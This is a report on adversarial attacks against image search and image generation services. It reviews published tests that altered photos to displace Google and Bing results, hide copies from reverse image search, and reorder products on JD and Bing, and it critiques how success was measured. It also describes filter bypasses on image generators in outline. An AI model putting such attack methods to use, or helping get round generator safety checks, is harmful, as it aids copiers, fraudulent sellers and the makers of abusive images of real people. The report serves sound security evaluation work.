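# Adversarial attacks on image generation and image search services: what is publicly known about their exposure

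## How image search and image generation services work, and what counts as an attack

An image search service takes a picture and returns similar ones, usually with links to the web pages or shops they came from. An image generation service takes a written request, sometimes with a picture attached, and returns a new picture. Both depend on machine-learning models. People have tried to make search services return the wrong products or overlook copied designs, and to make generators produce pictures that their operators forbid. In this report, an adversarial attack is an input designed to make a system fail in a way its operator did not intend.

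Operators of the large commercial services publish outlines of how their systems work, but not the models, the scores the models compute or the filter settings. Outsiders therefore test a service by submitting inputs and trying to infer from the outputs what happened in between.

### From a query photograph to a list of results

Suppose a shopper photographs an armchair in a café, with a coat hanging over one arm, and uploads the photo to find out where to buy the chair. The service first has to isolate the part of the photo that matters. *The Design and Implementation of a Real Time Visual Search System* (2019) reports that the Chinese retailer JD's platform starts by detecting the item and identifying its product category. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that at this stage Microsoft's search engine also extracted colours and facial features,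 wrote a caption for the photo and estimated whether the user wanted to shop.

Google now gives much of this work to Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. In an interview for *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026), Google engineering director Dounia Berrada explained that the model analyses the image alongside the user's question, picks out the separate objects and starts several visual searches at once. The user then reads one answer that combines the results. Test results from a service that ran one search per photo, as in older descriptions, may not apply to a service built this way.

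The next stage turns the picture into an embedding: a list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text, so that similar things lie close together. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a shopping platform on which every product photo becomes 128 numbers. No single one of those numbers needs to mean anything to a human reader, because the service uses only the distances between lists. Write $f$ for the model that produces embeddings, $q$ for the query photo, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ for two stored photos. The service should place $c_i$ above $c_j$ when

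$$\|f(q) - f(c_i)\| < \|f(q) - f(c_j)\|,$$

which is how Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, set out the problem. Two photos of the same armchair from different sides should give a small distance, and an armchair and a toaster a large one. Typed searches can work the same way. Bing explained in 2018 that its engineers train a model to place the words of a query and the relevant images near each other in one shared space.

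The service then compares the query with its index, the stored collection of images and embeddings. Operators compute the stored embeddings in advance and keep replacing them. *Visual Search at Alibaba* (2021) reports that Alibaba rebuilt the index of Pailitao, its image search for shoppers, every day. Google's shopping index holds more than 50 billion product listings, and Google refreshes over 2 billion of them every hour, according to Stein and Rincon (2025) in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*. The same photo can therefore return different results from one day to the next without an attack.

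Carefully comparing every query with billions of images would take too much computation, so services narrow the candidates in steps. Bing's 2018 system first used a description of each image that took very little computation to compare, which cut tens of billions of candidates to several million. It then used a single embedding to cut those to thousands, and ranked the rest with its full set of features. The whole process took less than 200 milliseconds. *Pailitao-VL* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, two-stage version of Alibaba's system. Embeddings reduce about a billion items to about a hundred, which a second model re-ranks. This model processes the query and candidates together, compares candidates in small groups, and grades each on a fixed four-level relevance scale so that the groups can be merged. The two models take 67 and 76 milliseconds per query.

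This design matters for security because the second model cannot correct omissions by the first stage, which uses little compute. If a correct match falls outside the first hundred, the second model never receives it, however good it is at telling armchairs apart.

The services then apply simple rules to the ranked results. Bing removed duplicates and adult content. The platform with the 128-number embeddings drops items whose price is far from that of the item the user is viewing, and reorders the rest by category. The user sees only the top results, called the visible list. Neither the user nor anyone testing the service can see the results ranked below this list.

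### From a text request to a picture

An image generator has fewer stages than an image search service, but more of them are there to block content. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, gives a harmless example, a request for a picture of a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf.

Before generating an image, the service uses a language model to check the request against the operator's rules, and refuses requests that break them. A language model may also rewrite the request. At OpenAI, the model that handles the conversation does this automatically to get a better picture. The original request about the cat and the otter doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter and asks for a warm, heartwarming style, which the user didn't mention.

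Services can rewrite prompts for safety as well as quality. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how this worked for DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft retired from its cloud service in March 2026. The service rewrote requests before the content filter checked them, adding guidance meant to steer them away from public figures, trademarked characters and violent or sexual content. Customers could not switch the rewriting off. The image model in such a service therefore receives different words from the ones a tester types. Both companies return the rewritten text to developers, so testers can record it, and a report that gives only the typed request is incomplete.

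The image model then produces the picture, which is checked again before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for its current image models, describes checks on the request, on any uploaded image and on the finished picture. All the checks around a generator make up its safety stack. The service displays the picture if it passes and otherwise sends the user a refusal. OpenAI's service may tell a developer whether it blocked the input or the output and name a broad category such as violence, but it withholds the internal labels and scores.

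### Perturbations, and how much the attacker can see

Much of the research on attacking image models concerns the perturbation: a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that alters how a model reads it. Researchers need a definition of "small" that does not depend on anyone's eyesight, and they usually set a limit on the change to any single pixel value. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the change, the altered image is $x + \delta$, subject to

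$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value in the image and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to 0 to 1, so they quote limits as fractions of 255. Under a limit of 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. The limit applies to each value separately, so every value in the image may change at once. Because the embedding depends on all the values together, changes too small to see at any one point can add up to a large change in the embedding.

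There is no agreed value of $\varepsilon$ below which a model is safe. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of models that read financial charts, tests limits no larger than 1/255. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about images and concludes that limits below 4/255 should not count as safe in evaluations.

That second result, like much of this literature, requires the attacker to have full access to the model, which researchers call white-box access. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines this as access to the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and in some cases its training pipeline. Gradients matter most because they show how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel value, which lets the attacker calculate a perturbation instead of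 guessing. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) makes a typical set of assumptions: the attacker knows everything about the model, may alter the image within the limit but not the accompanying text, and wants only to make the answer worse, not to force a particular wrong answer.

Outsiders have only black-box access to Bing and to ChatGPT's image generator, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, its scores or its filters. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that every customer uses. It justifies studying white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. NIST uses the term gray-box for the range of partial knowledge between the two.

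The information a black-box attacker gets varies by service. Some services that classify images return a confidence score with each answer, so an attacker can see from a change in the score whether the last alteration helped. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *QAIR* that an image search service returns a ranked list of unlabelled pictures without similarity scores, which makes even partial progress difficult to measure. An image generator returns either a picture or a refusal.

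A white-box result is some evidence about a closed service, but weaker evidence than its headline number suggests. An image made against one model sometimes misleads another, an effect researchers call transfer, so a weakness in an open model is a reason to suspect a similar one in a closed model. But *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* says in its ethics statement that nobody had tested whether its perturbation transfers, or whether it survives re-encoding, the routine recompression that many services apply to uploaded images. It concludes that the attack applies mainly to open models that receive the image directly. Finding out whether a particular commercial service has the weakness requires testing that service.

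Attacks also include simple image edits, not only invisible perturbations. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial tool that detects fraudulent web pages from their appearance. Among 4,600 samples that the tool had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple image edits rather than calculated perturbations. Real attackers may well prefer whatever method takes the least effort. The definition at the start covers such edits because it depends on purpose rather than technique.

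### Four kinds of failure

*The search misses what it should find.* Copiers have the clearest motive for this attack. Li and colleagues give the example of a rights-protection system that checks a graphic design by searching a database of protected designs and looking for the same one among the top results. A copier can escape the check by altering the copied design so that the search returns unrelated pictures, and the original designer bears the loss. Photographers can also look for unauthorised copies with a public search engine such as Bing Visual Search, which Microsoft says finds pages that include a given image.

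Image searches can also miss matches without an attacker. Chen and colleagues list poor lighting, cluttered backgrounds, objects in the way and watermarks among the conditions that cause errors in their kind of system. Testers therefore have to show that the service found the match from the unaltered photo before they can attribute a miss to an attack.

*Someone manipulates the order of the results.* The search still returns plausible products, but their order has been changed to benefit someone. Zhou and colleagues describe sellers who alter their own product photo to raise its ranking, or tamper with a competitor's photo to lower it. As the inequality above shows, the order depends on the distance between the query and each stored image, so changing the query can also reverse it. A dishonest advertising company that handles the shopper's photo before it reaches the search service could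 make such a change.

An attack can be profitable without drastically changing the search results. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) describes a hypothetical best-selling product A with two weaker rivals, B and C. A website that pretends to promote A shows altered photos of it, and a shopper who searches with one of those photos sees C first, then B, then A. The maker of A loses sales, and because the results look normal, shoppers don't know that someone has manipulated the ranking. The paper presents this as a scenario, not as an observed attack.

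*The generator shows a forbidden picture after a deliberate bypass.* NIST's glossary calls the wider category *misuse enablement*, which covers any circumvention of technical restrictions that an AI system's owner has placed on its use. The people who benefit want abusive images and cannot or will not make them by other means. Among such images, NIST's draft guidance from January 2025 names child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery of real people made without their consent. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of its latest image models could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, including political and sexual ones. Unlike a bad search result, this failure often harms someone who has never used the service and has no way to notice the request.

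*The generator complies with a plain request.* A user openly asks for a picture the rules forbid, and the generator produces it. This is not an attack, because the user hasn't circumvented anything. NIST's taxonomy likewise excludes failures that arise from flaws in design or implementation outside adversarial use. A report on exposure should still cover these failures. They harm the person in the picture as much as an attack would, and far more people can cause them because they require no skill.

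The distinction also affects how to read test results. A bypass technique's attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce forbidden pictures. If the service would have produced many of the same pictures in response to plain requests, that rate overstates the technique's effect. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with plain requests sent to the same service at about the same time.

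## Altered query images tested on commercial image search

Researchers have published at least five papers in which they sent altered photographs to a live commercial image search service. Four appeared between 2018 and 2021 and the fifth in 2025. Some researchers tried to replace the results with unrelated pictures, some tried to keep web pages with copies of a photo out of the results, and one group tried to reorder the products in the results. Reported success ranges from nothing measurable to 100%, and much of that range comes from the difference in goals.

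### Replacing the results on Google and Bing

Researchers calculate most perturbations for one particular image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images, so an attacker can alter another photo with almost no extra work. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues tested such a pattern on Google Images. They drew 100 photos at random from two research collections of landmarks in Oxford and Paris and searched for each with and without the pattern. When they added the pattern, 62.85% of the original results disappeared. In one example, the keyword that Google suggested for a photo changed from "monochrome" to "tree".

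A result can disappear without making the search worse for the user. Google has many photos of any famous building, and replacing one view of a college with another still adds to the count of missing results. The researchers acknowledged that they could not measure the loss of accuracy because they had no correct ranking for comparison. They also gave no figure for a harmless change, such as resaving the file, which might have displaced some results too.

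The laboratory results are another reason to read the Google figure cautiously. Those tests used six research models for which the right answers were known. A pattern calculated on the model under attack cut search accuracy by 48% to 68%, but a pattern transferred to a model with a different architecture cut it by only 8% to 24%. Google's model was closed, so the live test looks more like a transfer attack. The laboratory and Google figures are not directly comparable, but the loss of relevant results on Google was probably well below 62.85%.

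The 2021 *QAIR* study, by a different group of Li and colleagues based mainly at Alibaba, reports a much higher success rate against Bing Visual Search. The attack adapted each image to the results Bing returned. It succeeded on 98% of 1,000 images sampled from ImageNet, a large research collection of photos, using an average of 33 queries per image and a maximum of 200. An attempt succeeded if none of the first 100 results for the original photo appeared among the first 100 for the altered one.

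Thirty-three queries is very few compared with older methods, which could use up to 10,000 per image in the group's laboratory tests. On bird photos, the best older method succeeded 4% of the time, against 69% for the new method. On clothing photos, one older method did slightly better than the new one, 95% against 92%, but it used about 3,000 queries per image, while the new method used 35. A daily limit on requests might have made the older attacks impractical, but it would do much less against an attack that needs so few queries.

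The 98% figure somewhat overstates how well the attack works in practice. Bing's index may contain thousands of pictures similar to a given photo, so an attack can replace all of the first 100 results and still leave the user with relevant ones. Li and colleagues show an example of this in their appendix and call it a failure in practice, but it counts as a success by their criterion. They don't say how many of the 1,000 cases were like it.

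The changes may also have been easier to see than the paper suggests. On Bing, the researchers let each pixel value change by up to a tenth of its full range (about 25/255), twice their laboratory limit. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, discussed later in this section, describes changes of 16/255 as already relatively visible. But many of the Bing images may have stayed well under the 25/255 limit.

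Laboratory tests provide good evidence that the effect is real. On a collection of online product photos with known answers, altering the photos reduced the share of searches that ranked a correct product first from 72% to under 2%. But a correct product still appeared in the first thousand results for 83% of the altered photos, compared with 96% of the originals. The attack therefore mostly pushed the right products down the list, which is enough for a copier if the reviewer reads only the first page. In a two-stage service like Alibaba's, products pushed below the first hundred would also never reach the second model.

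The researchers chose Bing because it was the only image search they could query automatically, so the result doesn't show that Bing was weaker than its competitors. They warned that Microsoft updated the engine often and that some of their images might stop working within days. Neither this paper nor the one on Google mentions notifying the operator or receiving a reply, though Li and colleagues thank Bing for making its interface public.

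### Hiding copies from reverse image search

People use reverse image search to find out where a picture has appeared before, for example to check whether a dating profile uses someone else's photo or whether a news picture has been doctored. One technique for this is perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short fingerprint of zeros and ones that should barely change when someone resizes or recompresses the file. For fingerprints $h$ and $h'$ of $l$ bits each, the distance is the share of bits that differ:

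$$d(h,h') = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} |h_i - h'_i|.$$

The system treats two pictures as copies if the distance between their fingerprints falls below a threshold. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) altered photos so that the fingerprint changed a great deal while the picture looked much the same to a person. They then searched for the altered photos on TinEye, Google, Bing and Yandex.

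The researchers prepared the images on their own computers against publicly available hashing algorithms and did not adapt them to the engines' results, so an operator couldn't have detected the attack by looking for a run of near-identical queries. In the first round, which used five photos and six altered versions of each, TinEye and Google still found true matches for most of the altered images. The researchers then strengthened the changes and tested 50 photos of faces. They checked up to 50 results per search by hand, for a total of 2,578 results.

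| Search engine | True match in first ten, original photo | True match in first ten, altered photo | Irrelevant results, original photo | Irrelevant results, altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

The paper reports a 100% success rate on TinEye and Bing and 64% on Google. The Bing figure is misleading because Bing found a true match for only 17 of the 50 unaltered photos, so the attack had nothing to hide in the other 33. Bing did lose all 17 matches, which is a clear effect in a small sample. Google's figure barely changes when photos without an original match are excluded. Google found a match for 48 photos before the change and 18 after it, a loss of roughly 63%. Yandex kept more of its matches, but they were harder to find because it returned nearly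 fifteen times as many results for the altered photos, and most of those the researchers checked were irrelevant.

Because people judged whether each result was a true match, this test is a better measure of what a user would have experienced than the tests that only counted changed results. The trade-off was a small and unusual sample. The photos show models whose pictures circulate widely in advertising, and an unaltered photo returned 108.5 entries on Google on average. The results may not carry over to a private photo with two copies online.

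It is also unclear which part of the engines failed. The altered images combined a calculated perturbation with an ordinary photo edit. The researchers confirmed in the laboratory that such edits alone changed the fingerprint only slightly, but for the live test they report results only for the combination. Success against an engine also does not prove that it relies on fingerprints. Three years earlier, Bing's engineers had described a system built on embeddings, and a change that disturbs one kind of representation may well disturb the other.

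Hao and colleagues also tried the attack on a real piece of misinformation. After the US election of November 2020, a cropped frame from a video circulated with the claim that a Pennsylvania election worker was filling in ballots fraudulently. The full footage showed observers from both parties watching the worker copy out damaged ballots, as the rules required. A search for the cropped picture returned 160 matches on Google and 4 on TinEye, including a newspaper report that refuted the claim. After the researchers altered the picture, Google returned 11 matches and TinEye returned none. With a stronger alteration, neither returned any. This was a demonstration by the researchers, and the paper does not report that anyone spreading the claim had altered the picture in this way.

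The group limited the number and rate of its queries. It checked afterwards, and again three months later, that the engines had not added the altered pictures to their indexes, where they would have become planted images. Its ethics statement doesn't mention notifying the four operators.

The researchers ran initial tests of two defences. Combining five hashing algorithms on the server failed in the laboratory once they designed the attack against all five. Sending Google several slightly different versions of a suspicious picture and merging the results recovered some of the lost matches, though the researchers call that experiment preliminary. This would be practical for a fact-checker, who can run extra searches and tolerate some irrelevant results.

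Later work on fingerprints found large differences between algorithms. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested three that technology companies developed to recognise known illegal images, using 100 photos and strict limits on visible change and on queries. The most effective attack on each succeeded for 1% of images against Meta's PDQ, 28% against Apple's NeuralHash and 92% against Microsoft's PhotoDNA. They conclude that all three are notably robust, which seems hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result. An earlier attack had beaten PDQ 73% of the time, but with up to eight million queries, so a success rate means little without the number of queries used. Madden and colleagues did not test a search engine, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the 2021 ones. Meta modelled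 PDQ largely on pHash, the algorithm that Hao and colleagues used to prepare their 50 photos, but results for one are still weak evidence about the other.

### Reordering products on JD and Bing

*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* describes an attack meant to reorder the products in image search results without removing them. The researchers took the first five, ten or 25 products returned for a photo, picked a new order at random, and altered the photo to try to produce that order while keeping the products among the first 50 results. They tested this on JD SnapShop, the photo search service of the Chinese retailer JD, and then on Bing's Visual Search interface.

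Each trial could use at most 100 queries. JD allowed free users 500 queries a day, so the 200 trials with ten products could have taken up to 40 days on one account.

The score for each trial runs from −1 to 1, and a score of $s$ means that a share $(s+1)/2$ of all product pairs ended up visible and in the requested order. Since the requested order was random, an unaltered photo would score about 0, with half of the pairs right by chance. These are the results for the two larger tasks:

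| Service | Products to reorder | Trials | Mean score | Lowest | Highest | Pairs in requested order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | −0.511 | 0.822 | 59% |
| JD SnapShop | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | −0.346 | 0.346 | 52% |
| Bing | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | −0.378 | 0.733 | 58% |
| Bing | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | −0.406 | 0.360 | 50% |

With 25 products, the attack had almost no effect on JD and no measurable effect on Bing. With ten, it beat chance by eight or nine percentage points. Five products were much easier to control. On Bing, 105 trials averaged a score of 0.452, meaning about 73% of pairs came out as requested, and the best trial produced exactly the order the researchers wanted. Results with five products varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of 0.373 on JD and 0.379 on Bing. The paper describes the attack as effective on Bing, which fits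 the results for five products but overstates those for ten and 25.

The five-product result matters most to a dishonest seller, because shoppers look mostly at the top of the list and a seller who wants to pass two rivals does not need to control 25 positions. The seller can also discard failed attempts and publish only a photo that worked, so the average understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

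In the paper's main example, a photo of traditional Chinese clothing, 200 queries over about three minutes left the first product in place and exactly reversed the order of the next four. This required only small changes in JD's similarity scores. The scores for those four products ranged from 0.570 to 0.634 before the alteration and from 0.572 to 0.590 after it. JD returned these scores to anyone who used the interface, but the researchers deliberately ignored them because other services might not provide them. An attacker on JD at the time would therefore have had more information than the test assumed.

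Products that close together may change places rather easily. In a comparable laboratory task with five products, unguided random noise achieved about three quarters of the effect of the method the researchers later used on the live services.

Some orders are impossible, however good the attack. Suppose the embeddings of three products lie on a straight line at equal distances, with $c_2$ in the middle:

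$$c_1 = c_2 - o, \qquad c_3 = c_2 + o.$$

If product $c_2$ lies between $c_1$ and $c_3$, no query can rank them $c_1$, $c_3$, $c_2$, because any query closer to $c_3$ than to $c_2$ must rank $c_1$ last. The attack also met practical obstacles on JD. In searches for white shoes and for a vase, one of the chosen products dropped off the list. In a search for a machine-learning textbook, the 22nd to 50th results all had identical scores, and the attack could not separate them.

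The two services have similar scores in the table, but Bing was less exposed because it took larger alterations to reach them. On JD, the researchers changed no pixel value by more than 1/255, which nobody would notice. They found Bing less sensitive to changes that small, possibly because it processed uploaded images differently before comparing them, and the Bing results come from changes of up to 8/255. This gives the operator a modest advantage, since changes of 8/255 are still hard to see in many photos. The researchers do not mention notifying JD or Microsoft, and they warn that updates to the products or the ranking may change the results for the same photo.

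### Tests since 2024

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), the most recent measured test, covers Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. It tried to make a service treat a picture as belonging to a category the attacker had chosen, a more specific goal than in the earlier work. The researchers used CLIP, a publicly available model that relates images to words, as a stand-in for the closed systems, relying on alterations that fooled CLIP to fool the services too. The paper reports success rates of around 70% on Taobao and JD and 53% on Google, and concludes that Google resisted better. These are what it calls general success rates, from a scheme that sorts outcomes into several types, so they are not the share of searches in which the chosen category took over the results completely.

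This is the best public evidence that the weakness persisted after the models of 2021. The rates do not show whether services have become safer, because the goal, the images and the scoring all differ from the earlier tests. There seems to be no comparable recent measurement for Bing, TinEye or Yandex. The closest is an undated, second-hand summary, besthub.dev's *How a Near‑Invisible Image Can Make GPT‑5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 Spread False Claims*, which describes an altered picture of Donald Trump that Google, Bing and Yandex matched to Elon Musk. One picture is reason to run a proper test, but it is not enough to estimate a rate. It is unknown whether the 98% on Bing, or anything near it, would hold today.

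The older Google figures describe a service that Google has since replaced. SerpApi, a company that sells automated access to search results, reports in *How Google Replaced Search by Image with Google Lens* that Google has sent every search by image to Lens since February 2025, and that Lens returns different results from the old service. Now that Gemini combines several searches into one answer, an altered photo might produce wrong results in one search without affecting the answer, or Gemini might repeat the mistake in an answer that sounds more certain than a list of links would. None of the five tests measured these effects.

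Current services also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media* (2025) describes routine image processing and realistic synthetic pictures as growing challenges for these engines. In August 2025 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, which reports on searches it ran with screenshots from misleading videos about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, an air crash and other news. Full Fact had not altered the screenshots to deceive the system, but the AI-written overview gave false or misleading information for at least ten of the clips.

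## Measuring success when only the top of a ranking is visible

In a laboratory, researchers can check an attack against a list of correct matches. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), a study of models that match pictures with text, measures success as the share of originally correct matches that the attack pushes out of the top $k$ results. Testers of a live search service rarely have such a list. Bing was searching tens of billions of images in 2018, and nobody has marked which of them are good matches for a given photo.

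Most services withhold their similarity scores, so a tester can't tell when a product is close to losing its place. The visible list stops after perhaps 50 or 100 results, so a correct match that slips to 101st place looks the same as one that drops to ten-millionth. Outsiders also don't know what rules the service applies after comparing the images.

*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* reports that different sellers on JD reuse the same product picture. JD's interface returned scores, which showed that these listings could be scored differently, at 0.5700 and 0.5521 in one search. The researchers could not tell whether JD was combining several photos of each product, using the listing text or doing something else. If one seller's listing replaces another's, a tester will record a changed result even though the shopper sees the same picture of the same clothes.

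### Counting the results that disappear

For their 2021 attack on Bing, Li and colleagues had to define success using only the visible lists. Write $R_K(x)$ for the first $K$ results for a photo $x$, and $\delta$ for the change to the photo. The attack succeeds if the two lists have nothing in common:

$$R_K(x) \cap R_K(x+\delta) = \varnothing.$$

This overlap criterion does not require knowing the right answers, but it assumes that the first search returned good results.

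The researchers checked this in the laboratory, where they knew the right answers, by plotting the success rate against the drop in search accuracy. The two rose together, so the criterion is a reasonable way to compare attacks on the same collection. It is a much less reliable measure of how many users would get bad results, as the paper's figures for bird photos show.

That collection has about 59 photos of each species, and the criterion covered the first 16 results. The attack succeeded on 69 of 100 photos, but 56 of the 100 altered photos still returned at least one bird of the right species among those results. Even if those 56 include all 31 failures, the other 25 counted as successes. So in at least 25 of the 69 successful attacks, more than a third, the user would still have seen a bird of the right species.

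The problem is much smaller for product photos, because that collection has only about five pictures of each product. Once an attack removes the original 16 results, few correct pictures remain to replace them. The attack succeeded on 90% of these photos, and only 6% still returned a correct product among the first ten results.

Bing is more like the bird collection because it has so many similar pictures, which is why Li and colleagues used the first 100 results there. Suppose 5,000 pictures suit a photo equally well, and a harmless change to the photo makes the engine pick a new set of 100 from them at random. The old and new lists would share two pictures on average, but about 13% of the time they would share none, and the harmless change would count as a successful attack. With 50,000 suitable pictures, this would happen about 82% of the time. Search engines don't pick at random, so these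 figures are not estimates for Bing, but they illustrate how a cut-off of 100 can fail for common subjects, as in the paper's appendix example, where the new results were still relevant.

The criterion can also understate the damage. If 99 of the first 100 results disappear and the only one left is in 98th place, the attack counts as a failure, though few users would scroll that far.

An attempt also counts as a success only if the change to the photo stays within a set limit. One older method scored 0% on the bird photos because its changes were usually too large, even though it cut the share of searches with a correct first result from 61% to 13%. Li and colleagues' method scored 69%. It cut that share to 16% and did more damage than the older method further down the list. Success rates and query counts are therefore hard to compare across studies. *DAIR* (2021), for example, reports successful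 attacks on Bing Visual Search with several hundred queries, while Li and colleagues report an average of 33. That comparison is informative only if both studies used the same list length and the same limit on changes.

### Scoring a changed order

For the attack on product order, *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* scores every pair of the $k$ chosen products and takes the average:

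$$\tau_S = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is +1 if both products are visible and in the intended order. It is −1 if they are in the reverse order or if either one is not visible. When every chosen product is visible, the score equals Kendall's rank correlation, a standard statistic for comparing two orderings.

Suppose a photo returns products A, B and C, in that order, and the attacker wants B, C, A. There are three pairs. If the attack does nothing, B is still ahead of C, as intended, but A is wrongly ahead of both. One pair is right and two are reversed:

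$$\tau_S = \frac{1 - 1 - 1}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}.$$

Now suppose the attack removes A from the list and leaves B ahead of C. One pair is right, and the two pairs that include A count as −1 because A is missing. The score is again −1/3, even though the difference between these outcomes would matter a great deal to a seller of product A.

A single missing product can lower the score substantially. If the requested order is random, the pairs that include that product would otherwise average zero, so losing it lowers the expected score by $2/k$, which is 0.4 with five products, 0.2 with ten and 0.08 with 25. The average score for ten products on JD was 0.187, so losing one product per trial could hide an effect of that size. Bing's average of 0.001 for 25 products fits either an attack that did nothing or one that put some pairs in the right order but pushed a few products off the list.

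The attack's score also depends on how much of the ranking is visible. In one set of laboratory trials with five products and relatively large changes to the photo, the attack scored 0.368 when the researchers counted the whole ranking as visible, 0.152 when they counted only the first 50 results, and 0.030 when they counted only the first five. The highest score is the least useful to a dishonest seller, because in those trials the five products moved closer to the requested order but fell to about 1,280th place on average, far below anything a shopper would see.

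Researchers could avoid most of this ambiguity by reporting both the share of chosen products that stayed visible and the rank correlation among those that did.

### How much changes without an attack

Both measures compare one search with another, and the results of two searches can differ for reasons unrelated to the photo. The standard control in audits of text search is a duplicate of one test account. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), the duplicate has identical settings and runs the same searches at the same moments. Any difference between the two accounts must be noise, caused for instance by the company testing a new version on some users. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) used twin accounts on Amazon, and attributed a difference to personalisation only if it exceeded the difference between twins.

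The noise can be substantial. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 100 text queries to Google twice at the same time, from the same location and type of device. They measured the overlap between the two sets of sources, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average was 0.78, which for two lists of equal length means that about 12% of the sources on one list were missing from the other. In the 2018 test of altered photos on Google, about 63% of the original results disappeared. If image search then was as noisy as text search is now, ordinary variation would account for about 12 of those 63 percentage points.

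Noise on this scale is very unlikely to explain the 98% on Bing, because two lists of 100 that normally share most of their entries would almost never share none. But repeating the same search doesn't show how the service reacts to a harmless change in the input. When Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to text queries, such as adding a question mark or writing "what's" for "what is", the similarity of Google's results fell from 0.86 to 0.74. These figures use rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list.

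The closest equivalent for a photo is to save it again with slightly different compression, which leaves it looking the same. A sound test would submit the unaltered photo twice, a recompressed copy once and the attacked version once, all at about the same time. Only the change beyond what the controls produced would count as the attack's effect. Li and colleagues describe no such controls for their Bing test.

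Random noise of the same size as the attack's changes is a useful further control. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* reports a preliminary test on JD that used random changes of several sizes, with 50 attempts at each. At the largest size, almost all the chosen products vanished from the first 50 results, even though the aim was to keep them there. If a study had counted vanished products as successes on JD, random noise could have scored highly, and the result would have revealed little about the attack method.

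*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) cites an earlier finding that one text search on Google could affect the results of later searches within ten minutes. If image search works similarly, an attack that sends dozens of near-identical photos within a few minutes might change the results partly through its own search history. Testers can check for this by submitting the final altered photo from a new account some time later.

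*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* notes that search engines' programming interfaces sometimes return different results from their public web pages. Li and colleagues and the product-order researchers used Bing's programming interface, so people who uploaded the same photos to its website might have seen different results.

### Four engines without an attack

The services differ so much that the same raw result can mean different things on each. In *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine*, Jones and Oyen (2022) of Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted 380 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's image library, to Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex, and collected 154,191 results in June 2022. They had resized the pictures but had not altered them to deceive anyone.

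Each engine offered two lists, one of web pages that contain the uploaded image and one of similar images. On Google's list of web pages, the top result was the same image for 82% of the pictures in the "photograph" category. On its list of similar images, fewer than 15% of the top results were the same image in every category. The researchers suggest that Google may prefer variety in that list and may not be trying to return the uploaded picture. Testers who used that list to measure whether an attack hides a photo would have recorded a high success rate even with unaltered photos.

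Bing found the uploaded picture in its first ten web page results less than 21% of the time. This fits its poor results for unaltered faces in the 2021 test by Hao and colleagues. Yandex did best overall, even though it seemed to have indexed the fewest pages that mention Wikipedia, about 5 million against Google's 12.5 billion. By this rough estimate, index size doesn't explain the differences.

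The type of picture matters almost as much as the engine. Google returned the same image first for 82% of photographs but only 34% of diagrams. The published attacks mostly used photographs, but copiers have reason to hide graphic designs, which are probably closer to diagrams. An attack on designs might therefore look more successful because the engine finds fewer of them even without an attack.

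Jones and Oyen used perceptual hashes, the short image fingerprints described in the previous section, instead of human judges. They counted a result as correct if its fingerprint was close enough to that of the uploaded picture. This is a sensible way to find copies among 154,191 results, though it counts a different photo of the same armchair as incorrect. It would work poorly for an attack that changes fingerprints, because the fingerprint of a correct match might no longer be close to that of the altered photo. Testers would need to compare each result with the original photo instead.

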